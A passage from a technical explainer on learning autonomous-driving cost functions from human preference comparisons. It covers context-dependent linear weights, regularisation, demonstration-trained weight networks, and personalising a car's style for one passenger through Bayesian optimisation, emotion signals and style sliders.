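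The chosen pairs may also differ from the choices the planner will face. Sadigh and colleagues note that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used to train it. If the cost has the right form, choosing pairs actively does not bias the posterior, because each choice depends only on earlier answers. But if the form is wrong, the learned cost fits best on the kinds of pairs the algorithm asked about, which may be extreme.

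Suppose a careful rater's dislike of delay stops growing once delay reaches 1.0. Stop-and-wait then costs this rater 1.2 instead of 2.2, and they prefer it to B with probability 0.62. If the other weights are already correct, a linear cost can match this probability only by lowering the weight on delay from 1 to about 0.44. The planner then chooses between A and a slightly faster pass with delay 0.5, harshness 0.2 and lack of clearance 0.2. The rater's true costs are 1.2 for A and 1.1 for the faster pass, but the fitted costs are 0.76 and 0.82. The planner therefore chooses A, even though the rater would prefer the faster pass.

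Some batch methods in other fields avoid unusual questions by favouring examples that are typical of the data. Bıyık and Sadigh could not do this because they did not know how likely different control inputs were. A company with recorded drives knows from them which scenes are common, and from its planner which candidates compete in those scenes. It can draw its pool from these scenes and add rare, dangerous ones.

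Random pairs are still useful for checking the fit. If about a fifth of the questions use pairs drawn at random from ordinary driving, the team can fit the weights to the other answers and test how well they predict the answers to the random questions. Accuracy on the actively chosen pairs is a poor measure of the fit because the algorithm picked pairs whose answers were hard to predict.

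## Letting the weights depend on the driving situation

People may accept a narrow gap beside a parked car and object to the same gap beside a cyclist. A linear cost with fixed weights can't represent both preferences, no matter how many comparisons the team collects. The team can instead let the weights vary with the context. The fit is still a logistic regression, but there are many more weights to learn.

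### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose a rater in the running example gives delay and harshness a weight of 1 each in every scene. The rater gives clearance a weight of 0.5 if the obstacle is a parked car and 2 if it is a cyclist. The slow pass A has the same feature values in both scenes, and so does the quick pass B.

| | Parked car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance weight | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost of A | 1.05 | 1.2 |
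| Cost of B | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Probability that the rater picks A | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Any fixed weights predict the same probability for both scenes, so the mix of scenes in the data determines which mistake the car makes. If half of the answers come from each scene, the best single prediction is 0.53. With the other two weights held at 1, this corresponds to a clearance weight of 1.24, and the planner chooses A in both scenes, so the car slows down for every parked car. If four fifths of the answers come from scenes with parked cars, the fitted clearance weight is 0.80, and the planner chooses B when passing cyclists too.

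The problem barely shows in overall accuracy. On this pair, the correct weights predict 59% of the answers and the compromise weights predict 53%, a gap that could easily be missed with a small test set.

The importance of a cost term can also depend on road geometry. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, give the example of keeping to the lane centre, which matters on a straight road but less in a bend, where drivers drift from it. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) reports that the linear rewards that experts rely on do not generalise over a large set of driving situations.

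However, different answers in different scenes do not prove that the weights differ. Song and colleagues found a 92% preference for the human driver in pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, but only a 60% preference (304 of 503) in pairs that differed in progress alone. The feature differences were not the same in the two groups, so one set of weights might explain both results. To show that context matters, a team needs either pairs with similar feature differences in both contexts or a contextual model that predicts held-out answers better than a fixed one.

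### The contextual linear cost

Let $c$ be a list of numbers describing the context, with a constant 1 as its first entry. The contextual linear cost is

$$C(\tau,c)=w(c)\cdot\phi(\tau),\qquad w(c)=Wc,$$

where the matrix $W$ has one row for each feature and one column for each entry of $c$. The name describes the form of the cost and does not refer to one particular published method. In regression, the added terms are known as interactions.

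In the running example, $c=(1,x)$, where $x$ is 0 for a parked car and 1 for a cyclist. The rater's weights are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column contains the weights for a parked car, and the second contains the changes to those weights when the obstacle is a cyclist. Adding the columns gives the weights for a cyclist, (1, 1, 2).

The weights now vary between scenes, but the cost is still linear in the entries of $W$:

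$$C(\tau,c)=\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}\,\phi_i(\tau)\,c_j=\operatorname{vec}(W)\cdot\big(c\otimes\phi(\tau)\big).$$

Here $\operatorname{vec}(W)$ lists the columns of $W$ one after another, and $c\otimes\phi$ lists every product of a context entry and a feature. This is an ordinary linear cost with more features, so a team can reuse its logistic fit and information-gain rule by replacing $d$ with $c\otimes d$, and the loss remains convex. For A and B, $c\otimes d$ is (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) beside a parked car and (−0.6, 0.1, 0.5, −0.6, 0.1, 0.5) beside a cyclist.

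An answer in one context also changes the predictions in others. Suppose the fit starts with all three weights at 1 and no context effects, so the probability of A is 0.5 in both scenes. If the rater picks A beside the cyclist, one step of size 1 adds (−0.3, 0.05, 0.25) to both columns of $W$. This raises the probability of A to 0.65 beside a cyclist and to 0.58 beside a parked car, a scene the rater has not yet judged. If the rater then picks B beside the parked car, the next step changes only the first column, which both contexts share, and the probabilities fall to 0.57 and 0.49. The model has started to separate the two contexts, but every answer still updates the shared column.

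### What the context can and cannot do

Raters may dislike every drive in heavy rain, however the car behaves. A term $g(c)$ for this would cancel in any comparison within one scene:

$$\big[w(c)\cdot\phi(B)+g(c)\big]-\big[w(c)\cdot\phi(A)+g(c)\big]=w(c)\cdot d.$$

The answers cannot determine $g(c)$, so the team should leave it out of the fit. The team also should not compare learned costs between scenes, for example by calling a remote operator whenever the lowest cost exceeds 2.

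The cancellation requires a context that the car's trajectory does not change. Whether there is a cyclist on the road qualifies. The number of seconds the car spends within two metres of the cyclist does not, and belongs among the features. Context can change during a trajectory as long as the car does not cause the change, as when a traffic light turns red after three seconds. The cost is then a sum over time steps,

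$$C(\tau)=\sum_t w(c_t)\cdot\phi_t(\tau),$$

which is still linear in $W$, with $\sum_t c_t\otimes\phi_t$ as its features.

Linearity in $c$ also helps when perception is uncertain. If the perception system gives a probability $q$ that the obstacle is a cyclist, the planner can set $x=q$ and get exactly the expected cost. In the example, the clearance weight becomes $0.5+1.5q$. The planner switches from B to A when this weight passes 1, so it takes the slow pass once the probability of a cyclist exceeds one third. With a neural network that maps context to weights, setting $x=q$ does not generally give the expected cost. The team may still need to smooth $q$ over time, since the car would alternate between the two manoeuvres if $q$ fluctuated around one third.

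The columns of $W$ can be misleading. If a rater is twice as consistent when judging scenes with cyclists, the fitted weights there will be (2, 2, 4) instead of (1, 1, 2), and the second column becomes (1, 1, 3.5). This looks as if the rater minds delay more beside cyclists, although the ratios between the weights are the same. A team should compare those ratios between contexts, not single entries.

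### Keeping the number of weights under control

With 14 features, a linear cost has 14 weights. With five context variables and a constant, the contextual version has 14 × 6 = 84. The effects of the context variables add up, so if a cyclist raises the clearance weight by 1.5 and rain raises it by 0.5, the two together always raise it by 2. To model a separate effect for cyclists in the rain, a team has to add the product of the two variables to $c$. Adding all ten pairwise products would bring the total to 224 weights.

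This problem is worse for rare contexts. If cyclists appear in 2% of scenes, 1,000 comparisons drawn at random include about 20 with a cyclist, and those 20 answers would have to determine 14 changes in weight. Without regularisation, the fit could easily match the answers by giving those changes absurd values.

It therefore makes sense to penalise the context effects more heavily than the basic weights:

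$$\lambda_0\lVert w_{\text{base}}-w_0\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert W_{\text{context}}\rVert^2,$$

where $w_{\text{base}}$ is the first column of $W$, $W_{\text{context}}$ contains the other columns, and $w_0$ is again a set of hand-tuned weights. When $\lambda_1$ is very large, the model reduces to fixed weights. Suppose all the answers so far come from scenes with cyclists and require a certain total change in a weight. The penalty is lowest when the basic weight and the cyclist effect share this change in the ratio $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_0$. If $\lambda_1$ is four times as large, 80% of the change also applies beside parked cars, until answers from those scenes correct it.

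Penalizing the absolute values of the context effects instead of their squares sets many of them to exactly zero. This is useful when the team expects only a few effects to matter but doesn't know which. If two context variables usually occur together, however, the penalty may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. A simpler option is to list a few plausible effects in advance, such as clearance with cyclists, clearance with children and harshness with standing passengers. Allowing 10 of the 70 possible effects leaves 24 weights.

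Weights can also become negative in combinations of contexts that the data never contained. If delay has a basic weight of 1, and rain and the presence of a child each reduce it by 0.6, the weight is −0.2 when both are present. The planner would then favor trajectories with more delay. For context variables between 0 and 1, the lowest value a weight can reach is its basic value plus all the negative entries in the rest of its row. Constraining this sum to be at least zero during fitting prevents negative weights and keeps the problem convex.

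### Choosing scenes as well as trajectories

A query now consists of a scene and two trajectories, and the choice of scene matters as much as the choice of pair. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a rater. Under one, the clearance weight is always 2, while under the other it is 2 beside cyclists and 0.5 beside parked cars. Asking about A and B beside a cyclist provides no information about which hypothesis is right, because both predict the same preference probability, 0.62. Asking about the same pair beside a parked car provides about 0.02 bits. A selection rule that searches only for pairs within a given scene might never select the parked-car query.

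In a simulator, the team can show the same two trajectories twice and change only the obstacle. Any systematic difference in the answers must then come from the context, provided that raters notice the obstacle and the team assigns them to scenes at random, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for effects of context. Detecting the difference may take many answers. To distinguish 44% from 62% with a conventional test (5% significance, 80% power), the team needs about 110 answers in each scene. If the trajectories differ twice as much in every feature, the probabilities become 38% and 73%, and about 27 answers in each scene are enough.

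Contexts that occur together cause the same problem as features that rise and fall together. If every cyclist in the data is on a city street, the team cannot tell from the answers whether raters want more clearance because of the cyclist or because of the city. The team needs some scenes with cyclists on country roads and some city scenes without cyclists. Recorded drives may contain few of these, so simulation is a good way to get them.

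The computation also grows but remains manageable. If the planner proposes 50 trajectories for each scene, there are 1,225 pairs per scene and about 1.2 million in a pool of 1,000 scenes, but scoring a random part of the pool is usually enough. Sampling a posterior over 84 weights by small random steps is slow, so the team may prefer to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the fitted weights.

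### Changing the features instead of the weights

The cost can also depend on context through its features. In the running example, the designer could multiply the lack of clearance by 0.25 whenever the obstacle is a parked car and keep the weight fixed at 2. The costs would be the same as before, with one clearance weight to learn instead of two. But if the right factor is 0.5, learning from comparisons can't correct the 0.25, because the designer has built it into the feature.

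*Sample Complexity Characterization for Linear Contextual MDPs* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses both designs for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. In the first model, known features vary with the context and the unknown weights stay the same, while in the second the features are fixed and the weights vary. The paper's example of the second model is an autonomous car that meets several traffic patterns, where the same features matter to different degrees in each pattern.

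They prove an upper bound on the number of episodes each model needs to reach a given performance. The bound for varying weights is larger by a factor of about $K\,p_{\max}/p_{\min}$, where $K$ is the number of possible actions and $p_{\max}/p_{\min}$ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability density of reaching any state under any policy and context. The factor $K$ appears because the algorithm sometimes acts at random to collect data it can use in every context, and the ratio appears because the algorithm reuses data from contexts in which the agent visited different states.

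Since these are upper bounds for two particular algorithms, they do not prove that varying weights always need more data. Neither bound covers learning from comparisons. The comparison between the two models also assumes that someone already knows how context changes the features. When $w(c)=Wc$, the model with varying weights can be rewritten as one with fixed weights, using the products $c\otimes\phi$ as context-dependent features. This increases the number of features, and both bounds grow with the cube of that number, so going from 14 to 84 would multiply them by 216.

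A feature can also measure the distance from a preferred value that depends on the context. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* uses this design for two small indoor vehicles whose passengers want to talk. Each term in its cost has the form

$$\frac{w_x}{\sigma_x}\,\big|f_x-f_x^\star(c)\big|,$$

where $f_x$ is a feature, $\sigma_x$ sets its scale and $f_x^\star(c)$ is its preferred value. The preferred speed depends on the curvature of the path, and the preferred separation depends on the distance to the nearest object. The weights stay the same whether the vehicles travel side by side or in single file past an obstacle.

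In simulation, the vehicles stayed side by side 60% to 92% of the time, depending on the direction and whether there were obstacles, compared with 34% to 56% for the human drivers. The drivers alternated every few seconds between a close, staggered formation and a wider one, with typical sideways distances of 0.65 and 1.41 metres. The planner instead kept a single distance of about 1.16 metres. A more detailed map of preferred distances would not have helped much, because position along the route explained less than a tenth of the variation in formation. Context-dependent weights have the same limit, because they can explain only differences that the recorded context predicts. The researchers changed several weights after the fit, because fitting single moments misses problems that build up over a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides.

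If the deviation is squared, a preferred value that varies with context is a special case of the contextual linear cost. Suppose the preferred speed is 12 metres per second on a straight road and 8 in a bend. The two costs are

$$(v-12)^2=v^2-24v+144,\qquad (v-8)^2=v^2-16v+64.$$

The constants cancel in same-scene pairs, leaving a weighted sum of $v^2$ and $v$ in which the weight on $v$ changes from −24 to −16. A team can therefore learn preferred values from comparisons by including both a feature and its square. This method does not work for the absolute deviations in the side-by-side paper.

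*ZipMPC* (2025) reports a similar effect. It learns the cost of a controller with a short planning horizon by imitating a controller with a longer one. The learned weight on sideways deviation was positive in right-hand bends and negative in left-hand bends, and it correlated strongly with the average curvature of the road ahead. In effect, the cost moved the preferred path towards one side of the track before each bend. A ban on all negative weights would have prevented this, so such a ban should apply only to features for which more is always worse.

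### Learning from a crowd how activities change the cost

Jain, Das and colleagues (2014), in *PlanIt*, learned a cost that depends on what people are doing. For example, a robot crossing a living room should not pass between a person and the television, but the same path is fine when nobody is watching. Volunteers on a website watched short videos of a simulated robot and marked parts of each path as good, neutral or bad, rather than comparing pairs of paths. The dataset had 2,500 trajectories in 122 simulated bedrooms and living rooms and covered six activities, including watching, working and walking.

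PlanIt's cost is a product over the points on the path, not a sum:

$$\Psi(\tau)=\prod_i \Psi_{a_i}(t_i),$$

where $t_i$ is a point on the path and $a_i$ is the activity it affects. Every factor is positive, so the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\Psi(\tau)=\sum_i\log\Psi_{a_i}(t_i).$$

Two points with costs of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, have a product of 0.1, and their logarithms, −1.61 and −0.69, add up to −2.30. The logarithm preserves the ranking of the trajectories, so a planner that minimises a sum can use the logarithms as costs. However, any point with a cost below 1 lowers the total, so trajectories must have the same number of points to be compared fairly.

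The logarithm makes the cost additive along the path, but not linear in its 30 parameters. These parameters describe how the cost varies with angle and distance around each activity, and some of them also appear in normalising constants. Raters also did not indicate which activity a bad segment disturbed, so the fitted model averages over the possible activities at each point, and the logarithm of an average is not a weighted sum. Jain and colleagues fitted the model by alternating between estimating which activity each bad segment disturbed and updating the parameters. A contextual linear cost with one context variable per activity would be easier to fit, but a designer would first have to choose features that capture these spatial patterns.

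The test measured how often each method ranked a worse trajectory above a better one, in rooms it had not seen.

| Cost function | Errors in bedrooms | Errors in living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52% | 48% |
| Staying far from objects | 46% | 42% |
| Hand-written count of interrupted activities | 30% | 23% |
| PlanIt, trained on the same type of room | 32% | 19% |
| PlanIt, trained on the other type of room | 27% | 17% |

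Planning with knowledge of the activities worked far better than keeping a distance from everything. Learning had a smaller advantage over the hand-written count, and with standard errors of 3 to 6 percentage points, the difference in bedrooms could be due to chance. PlanIt did better in bedrooms after training on living rooms than after training on other bedrooms. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because living rooms had fewer simultaneous activities and were easier to learn from. For driving, this is a reason to begin with scenes where only one context variable matters.

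The learned patterns were also easy to interpret. People watching television minded the robot most when it crossed close in front of them. When two people were talking, the pattern was symmetric between them.

### Asking about one feature across contexts

Comparisons within one scene show only indirectly how context changes a feature's importance, through the feature's trade-offs with other features. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, ask about the feature directly. They show a person two states of a robot arm, possibly in different contexts, and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from a stove. The person can also call the states equal, for instance when the stove is off in both and the distance makes no difference.

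A small neural network uses these answers to learn a *calibrated feature*, which takes the original feature and the full state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. The algorithm then learns a linear reward on the calibrated features from ordinary comparisons. The network captures how context changes each feature, while the weights capture how the person trades the features off against each other, so only the weights need relearning when the task changes.

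A driving team could ask the same kind of question about clearance. Suppose a rater judges a lack of clearance of 0.4 beside a parked car to be as bad as 0.1 beside a cyclist. The clearance weight beside a cyclist must then be four times the weight beside a parked car, which matches the example's weights of 0.5 and 2. One such answer can determine a ratio that would take many comparisons of A and B to estimate. But the rater has to judge only the clearance and ignore how dangerous the scene looks overall, which may be difficult.

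Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features and two context variables, such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. They compared the method with networks that learned a shared representation from 1, 10, 25 or 50 reward functions. Every method first received the same number of training queries (100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three), then learned ten new rewards from further comparisons.

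With 5 to 10 further comparisons, the calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15%. They reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with about a tenth as many comparisons, not counting the initial queries. If two methods each start with 100 initial queries and then need 10 and 100 comparisons, their totals are 110 and 200. The total saving approaches a factor of ten only if the team reuses the calibrated features for many rewards. The method was also given the affected feature in tests where context affected only one. It still outperformed the alternatives when context affected all three features, but by a smaller margin.

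Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person depending on how sharp it was, and how far to stay from a stove depending on how hot it was. They answered 100 queries for each feature, then rated four versions of it without knowing which was which. These were the original and versions calibrated on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 answers. Participants rated every calibrated version significantly higher than the original. Ratings improved significantly between 25 and 50 answers and levelled off after that.

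Six of the twelve participants shared a similar preference for the distance from a person, and the other six had five variations among them. For the stove, seven broadly agreed and the other five each wanted something different. A context effect learned from a group may therefore suit only about half of its members.

The learned features failed in some special cases, and in the simulations the method did not learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off. The stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, so the stove was almost never exactly off in training. Driving data have the same weakness if a context such as a closed lane or an ambulance is rare. The experiments also used single robot positions rather than trajectories, and none involved driving.

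### Networks that predict the weights from demonstrations

Most research on situation-dependent driving costs uses demonstrations. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used recordings of human drivers to fit separate linear rewards for different driving environments. The learned rewards outperformed those that experts had tuned by hand. The recordings came from static environments with object recognition switched off, so this result covers road geometry but not cyclists or other traffic.

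Separate rewards require someone to define the environments, and the car has to recognise which one it is in. The neural network in *Driving Style Encoder* avoids both steps. In each planning cycle, it receives the features and actions of all the trajectories the planner has just sampled, and it outputs the linear weights for the next cycle. Training adjusts the network so that the human trajectory becomes more likely among the planner's candidates. The network outperformed a method that sorted demonstrations into clusters and learned one set of weights for each, but it only matched linear rewards that used prior knowledge of the situation. A team that can list its important situations and detect them reliably may therefore gain little from the network.

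*RiskMap* (2024) also generates cost weights from context, using small networks trained on expert trajectories. It found that most of its training objectives pushed the costs of different trajectories towards similar values, so it added another term to counteract this. Comparisons counteract it naturally, since each answer pushes the costs of two trajectories apart.

Huang, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *DTPP*, measured how much varying the weights helps. Their planner uses ten features. Four describe the car's own motion, five are learned descriptions of its interaction with other road users, and one measures closeness to them. A network predicts a separate set of weights for each scene. The researchers trained it by inverse reinforcement learning on 100,000 recorded scenarios from nuPlan, then tested the planner in 200 simulated scenarios of 15 seconds each.

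| Version of the planner | Other road users replay the recording | Other road users react |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Same weights in every scene | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| Without the closeness feature | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Without the learned interaction features | 79.3 | 79.7 |

Letting the weights vary raised the score by 3.5 and 4.8 points out of 100. In a test of 200 scenarios, that is equivalent to eight to eleven scenarios improving from 0 to 90, so a larger test could give a noticeably different gain. Removing the learned interaction features lowered the score by about ten points, so missing features hurt this planner more than fixed weights did.

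The same networks could learn from comparisons. If a network with parameters $\Theta$ predicts the weights $w_\Theta(c)$, the gradient for one comparison is

$$(p-y)\,\sum_i d_i\,\frac{\partial w_{\Theta,i}(c)}{\partial\Theta},$$

which is the logistic gradient passed back through the network. But the loss is no longer convex, and a network has far more parameters than the 84 entries of $W$. DTPP had 100,000 demonstrations to learn from, each of them more informative than a comparison.

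A team with plenty of recordings and few comparisons could combine the two. It would train a network on demonstrations, freeze its predicted weights $w_{\text{demo}}(c)$, and use comparisons to learn only a correction:

$$C(\tau,c)=\big(w_{\text{demo}}(c)+Wc\big)\cdot\phi(\tau).$$

Since $w_{\text{demo}}(c)\cdot d$ is a known number for each pair, fitting $W$ is again a logistic regression. With strong regularisation, the car would drive like the recorded drivers except where raters consistently wanted something different. Neither Rosbach and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested such a combination, so a team would need to use held-back comparisons to check that the correction improves on the network alone.

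## Learning one passenger's driving style

When the rater is the passenger, they must take two rides to give each answer. Some of those rides will be unpleasant because the algorithm has to try settings it has little data on, and the passenger's taste may change before it has finished. A good first guess therefore matters more than it does with a crowd of raters, and the obvious one is the way the passenger drives.

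### Whether passengers want their own style

The main evidence against copying the passenger's driving style comes from a study by Basu and colleagues, in which the 15 student participants mostly preferred a more defensive style than their own. The researchers scored each style's defensiveness by averaging normalised features such as following distance, braking distance before a junction and turning speed (with its sign reversed). The students rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving, and the researchers treated the style rated highest for everyday use as the preferred one.

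The students were not supposed to recognise their own driving, but in a pilot some did, from jerky steering and premature braking caused by the simulator's controls. For the main study, the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings. The defensiveness of the style students thought was their own then correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of students still preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs. One student complained that a car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own drive. A passenger who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore not want one that copies their actual driving.

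On one task, changing lanes behind a slowing car and merging back, the students on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The aggressive and defensive cars on that task were only 0.55 points apart in defensiveness, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 on the other tasks, and several students had driven more defensively than the defensive car. On every task, the students could only pick the best of four styles, so the study shows in which direction their preferences differed from their own driving, but not by how much.

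In the thesis that includes this study, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) goes on to learn from the passenger's answers to questions instead of from their driving. Other researchers still aim for the passenger's own style. In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 55 hours of simulated driving by 50 people and adapted the last stage of a driving network to imitate individual drivers. They measured how closely the car's driving resembles the driver's, not whether the driver would enjoy the ride.

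### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the planner settings a passenger likes best. It treats the planner as a black box and estimates a utility for each setting, without using trajectory features to explain the passenger's choices.

Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, use it to tune an MPC planner. At each step, the planner's cost is

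$$\Delta t\,\big(1+w_1a_{\text{acc}}^2+w_2a_{\text{brake}}^2+w_3a_{\text{lat}}^2+w_4j_{\text{long}}^2+w_5j_{\text{lat}}^2\big),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the travel time for the step, the $a$ terms are forward, braking and sideways acceleration, and the $j$ terms are lengthwise and sideways jerk. A second of travel costs 1, so each weight is a price in seconds. With a braking weight of 0.1, braking at 2 metres per second squared for one second costs as much as arriving 0.4 seconds later. The algorithm searches over the exponents $\theta_i$ in $w_i=10^{\theta_i}$, because multiplying a weight by ten matters more than adding a fixed amount.

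The search repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm chooses two settings, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and the car drives the route once with each.
2. The passenger picks the better drive.
3. The algorithm updates a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives every setting an estimated utility $g(\theta)$ and an uncertainty.

After the last comparison, the car adopts the setting with the highest estimated utility.

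The model of the passenger is close to Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(\theta_a)-g(\theta_b)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in the passenger's judgement. To choose a pair, the algorithm maximises the expected utility of the better of its two settings. Suppose the best setting so far has a known utility of 0. Pairing it with a similar setting, with an estimated utility of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 0.008. Pairing it with a little-known setting, at −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.20. The algorithm chooses the second pair, although it expects the new setting to be worse. This is how exploration makes the passenger uncomfortable.

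A black-box search can accommodate tastes that no feature measures, and the passenger judges the driving itself. However, the estimated utilities apply only to routes like the ones the passenger has experienced. The method also assumes that utility changes smoothly with the settings, which is reasonable on an empty track, where the car gradually slows as the weights rise. In the running example, though, the planner drives A for every clearance weight from 1 to 12 (with the other two weights at 1) and then switches to stop-and-wait. The passenger's utility is flat over that range and jumps at its ends, so many comparisons would show the same drive twice.

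### A virtual decision maker

Theiner and colleagues found that ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation needed an impractical number of drives for more than three parameters. They therefore initialised the algorithm with a virtual decision maker, a program that uses recordings of human driving to answer comparisons.

The researchers told advanced drivers to drive either comfortably or quickly and recorded 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometre handling track. They used four of the five resulting styles to fit a model of typical human driving at each point on the track, including how much it varies. The utility of a setting is the log-likelihood of its simulated lap under this model. Five values for each of the five exponents give 3,125 settings and about 4.9 million pairs. The researchers kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences in utility and entered the virtual answers for them before the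 passenger's first comparison. These pairs mostly show which regions are bad, so the passenger can still decide between the good ones.

The algorithm assigns more noise to the virtual answers than to the passenger's. If two settings differ in utility by 2 and the passenger's $\sigma$ is 1, the model predicts that the passenger picks the better one 92% of the time. With five times the noise, the predicted rate for the virtual decision maker is only 61%, so a contradictory answer from the passenger counts for more than a virtual one. The virtual answers still affect which questions the algorithm selects. If they lower the estimate for the little-known setting from −0.5 to −3, the pair containing that setting scores only 0.0004, and the algorithm no longer selects it.

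Theiner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated passenger who judged laps by their likelihood under the fifth style. In one run, the standard method took about 60 comparisons to find a setting as good as the one the new method found in its first comparison. For a real passenger, 60 comparisons would require 120 laps, or 288 kilometres. The standard method levelled off after 70 comparisons at a worse setting than the new method reached. In five runs of each method, limited to 50 comparisons, the new method was consistently better.

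The new method also tried fewer inadequate styles than the standard method. Theiner and colleagues show this with plots of speed and acceleration but do not give a count. The standard method tried excessive speeds, needlessly slow cornering, and hard braking or acceleration in bends. The new method mostly avoided these, and even the worse of its two settings often beat both settings of the standard method.

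The simulation favours the virtual decision maker, because the simulated passenger's tastes came from the same kind of drivers on the same track. A real passenger might want a more defensive style than any of the four recorded. A team could reduce this bias by recording people told to drive as they would with a nervous passenger. Nobody has yet shown that the head start also occurs with real passengers.

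### Inferring comparisons from emotions

Asking for comparisons also interrupts the ride. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) avoids this by assuming that the car can measure the passenger's emotions. It treats whichever of two rides has the higher mean emotion score as the preferred one.

The method adds up three costs over a ride: driving below top speed, acceleration, and motion sickness. A separate model predicts motion sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting), and its cost rises steeply just before symptoms become noticeable. The weights are a softmax of three unrestricted numbers,

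$$w_i=\frac{e^{\eta_i}}{e^{\eta_1}+e^{\eta_2}+e^{\eta_3}},$$

so they are always positive and add up to 1. For example, $\eta=(2,0,0)$ gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The algorithm samples the posterior over $\eta$, as in the fit of a linear cost, and the controller uses the average weights. It selects pairs of recorded rides by volume removal. Each pair must include at least one new ride, and the costs of the two rides must not be practically identical.

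This form can make the model overconfident. Suppose two one-minute rides differ only in speed, 17 against 19 metres per second. Their speed costs, summed over 240 control steps, differ by about 10.8. Even with equal weights of one third, the model predicts that the passenger will choose the faster ride 97% of the time, though a passenger might hardly notice the difference. A separate estimate of the passenger's consistency would correct the overconfidence.

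The experiments used three simulated passengers, each tested at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice's emotion score equals her speed. Bob's rises with speed but falls with acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey's rises with speed until her symptoms reach level 1, when it drops below −1,000. For each combination of passenger and susceptibility, the algorithm learned from 256 rides of up to a minute, which could take a real passenger more than four hours.

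The mean emotion score on four test rides improved in seven of the nine combinations. For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, the gain is fragile because only one of the four rides improved. Two versions that each used only two of the three costs did best in four combinations each, and the full version did best in one. The learned weights did not measure the passengers' tastes. Bob's emotion formula stayed the same, but his learned weight on motion sickness was 0.81 at low susceptibility and 0.03 at high. Acceleration causes motion sickness, so different weights can fit the same comparisons.

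### Whether the mean emotion score identifies the better ride

The experiments cannot test the assumption about emotions, because the program uses mean emotion both to label each pair and to judge the result. This matters for Zoey's worst result, at high susceptibility, where one of her four test rides kept her above the symptom threshold for 7.75 seconds. That ride's mean score was −135, which lowered the average from 0.75 for the other three rides to −33 for all four.

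Those few seconds affect the mean noticeably only because the penalty is so large. A real emotion detector would probably have a bounded scale. If Zoey's score fell to −1 instead, that ride would have a mean of about 0.53, while a ride at a steady 12 metres per second without symptoms would have a mean of 0.48. The algorithm would rank the ride that made her ill higher, even though avoiding illness matters most to her. An average depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order, and the spacing of an emotion detector's scores may not be meaningful.

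A passenger's emotions also depend on things other than the driving. A phone call may make them happy, or heavy traffic may make them tense. Two recorded rides rarely take place in the same traffic, so the comparison loses the advantage of a common starting state, and the fit may wrongly attribute the effect of an empty road to the weights.

A team can test the assumption by asking passengers directly to compare pairs of short rides from a sample. With 50 pairs, the mean score would have to match at least 33 answers to be clearly better than chance. It should also predict the answers better than simple alternatives, such as the lowest score during the ride. If the lowest score does better, the team should use it for the labels.

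### A style slider and a driver profile

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces human labels with rules that compare the aggressiveness of two actions. An action's score rises with speed and throttle. When another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as the gap shrinks and as the car moves further from the lane line. A network learns a style value from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with "more aggressive" in place of "preferred". A second network learns to imitate human driving with a given style value, which the user sets on a slider from −1 to 1.

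The comparisons don't reflect anyone's taste, which enters only when the user moves the slider. One slider is quick to adjust, but it limits the user to the designers' idea of aggressiveness. Someone who likes high speeds and long gaps cannot ask for both. The rules can also count a cautious action as aggressive. If the obstacle in the running example is a vehicle, the slow pass A gets points for aggressiveness because it moves further aside, although its lower speed and larger gap count against aggressiveness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the same slider position can feel aggressive in one scene and timid in another. In 20 simulated scenarios, the car safely completed 92% of the distance on average.

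*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a driver profile instead. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. One network turns the profile into a list of numbers, and training brings that list close to a summary of the same person's driving. A large model that takes camera images and language as input then uses the list to adjust the car's speed and steering. A new user only has to fill in the profile.

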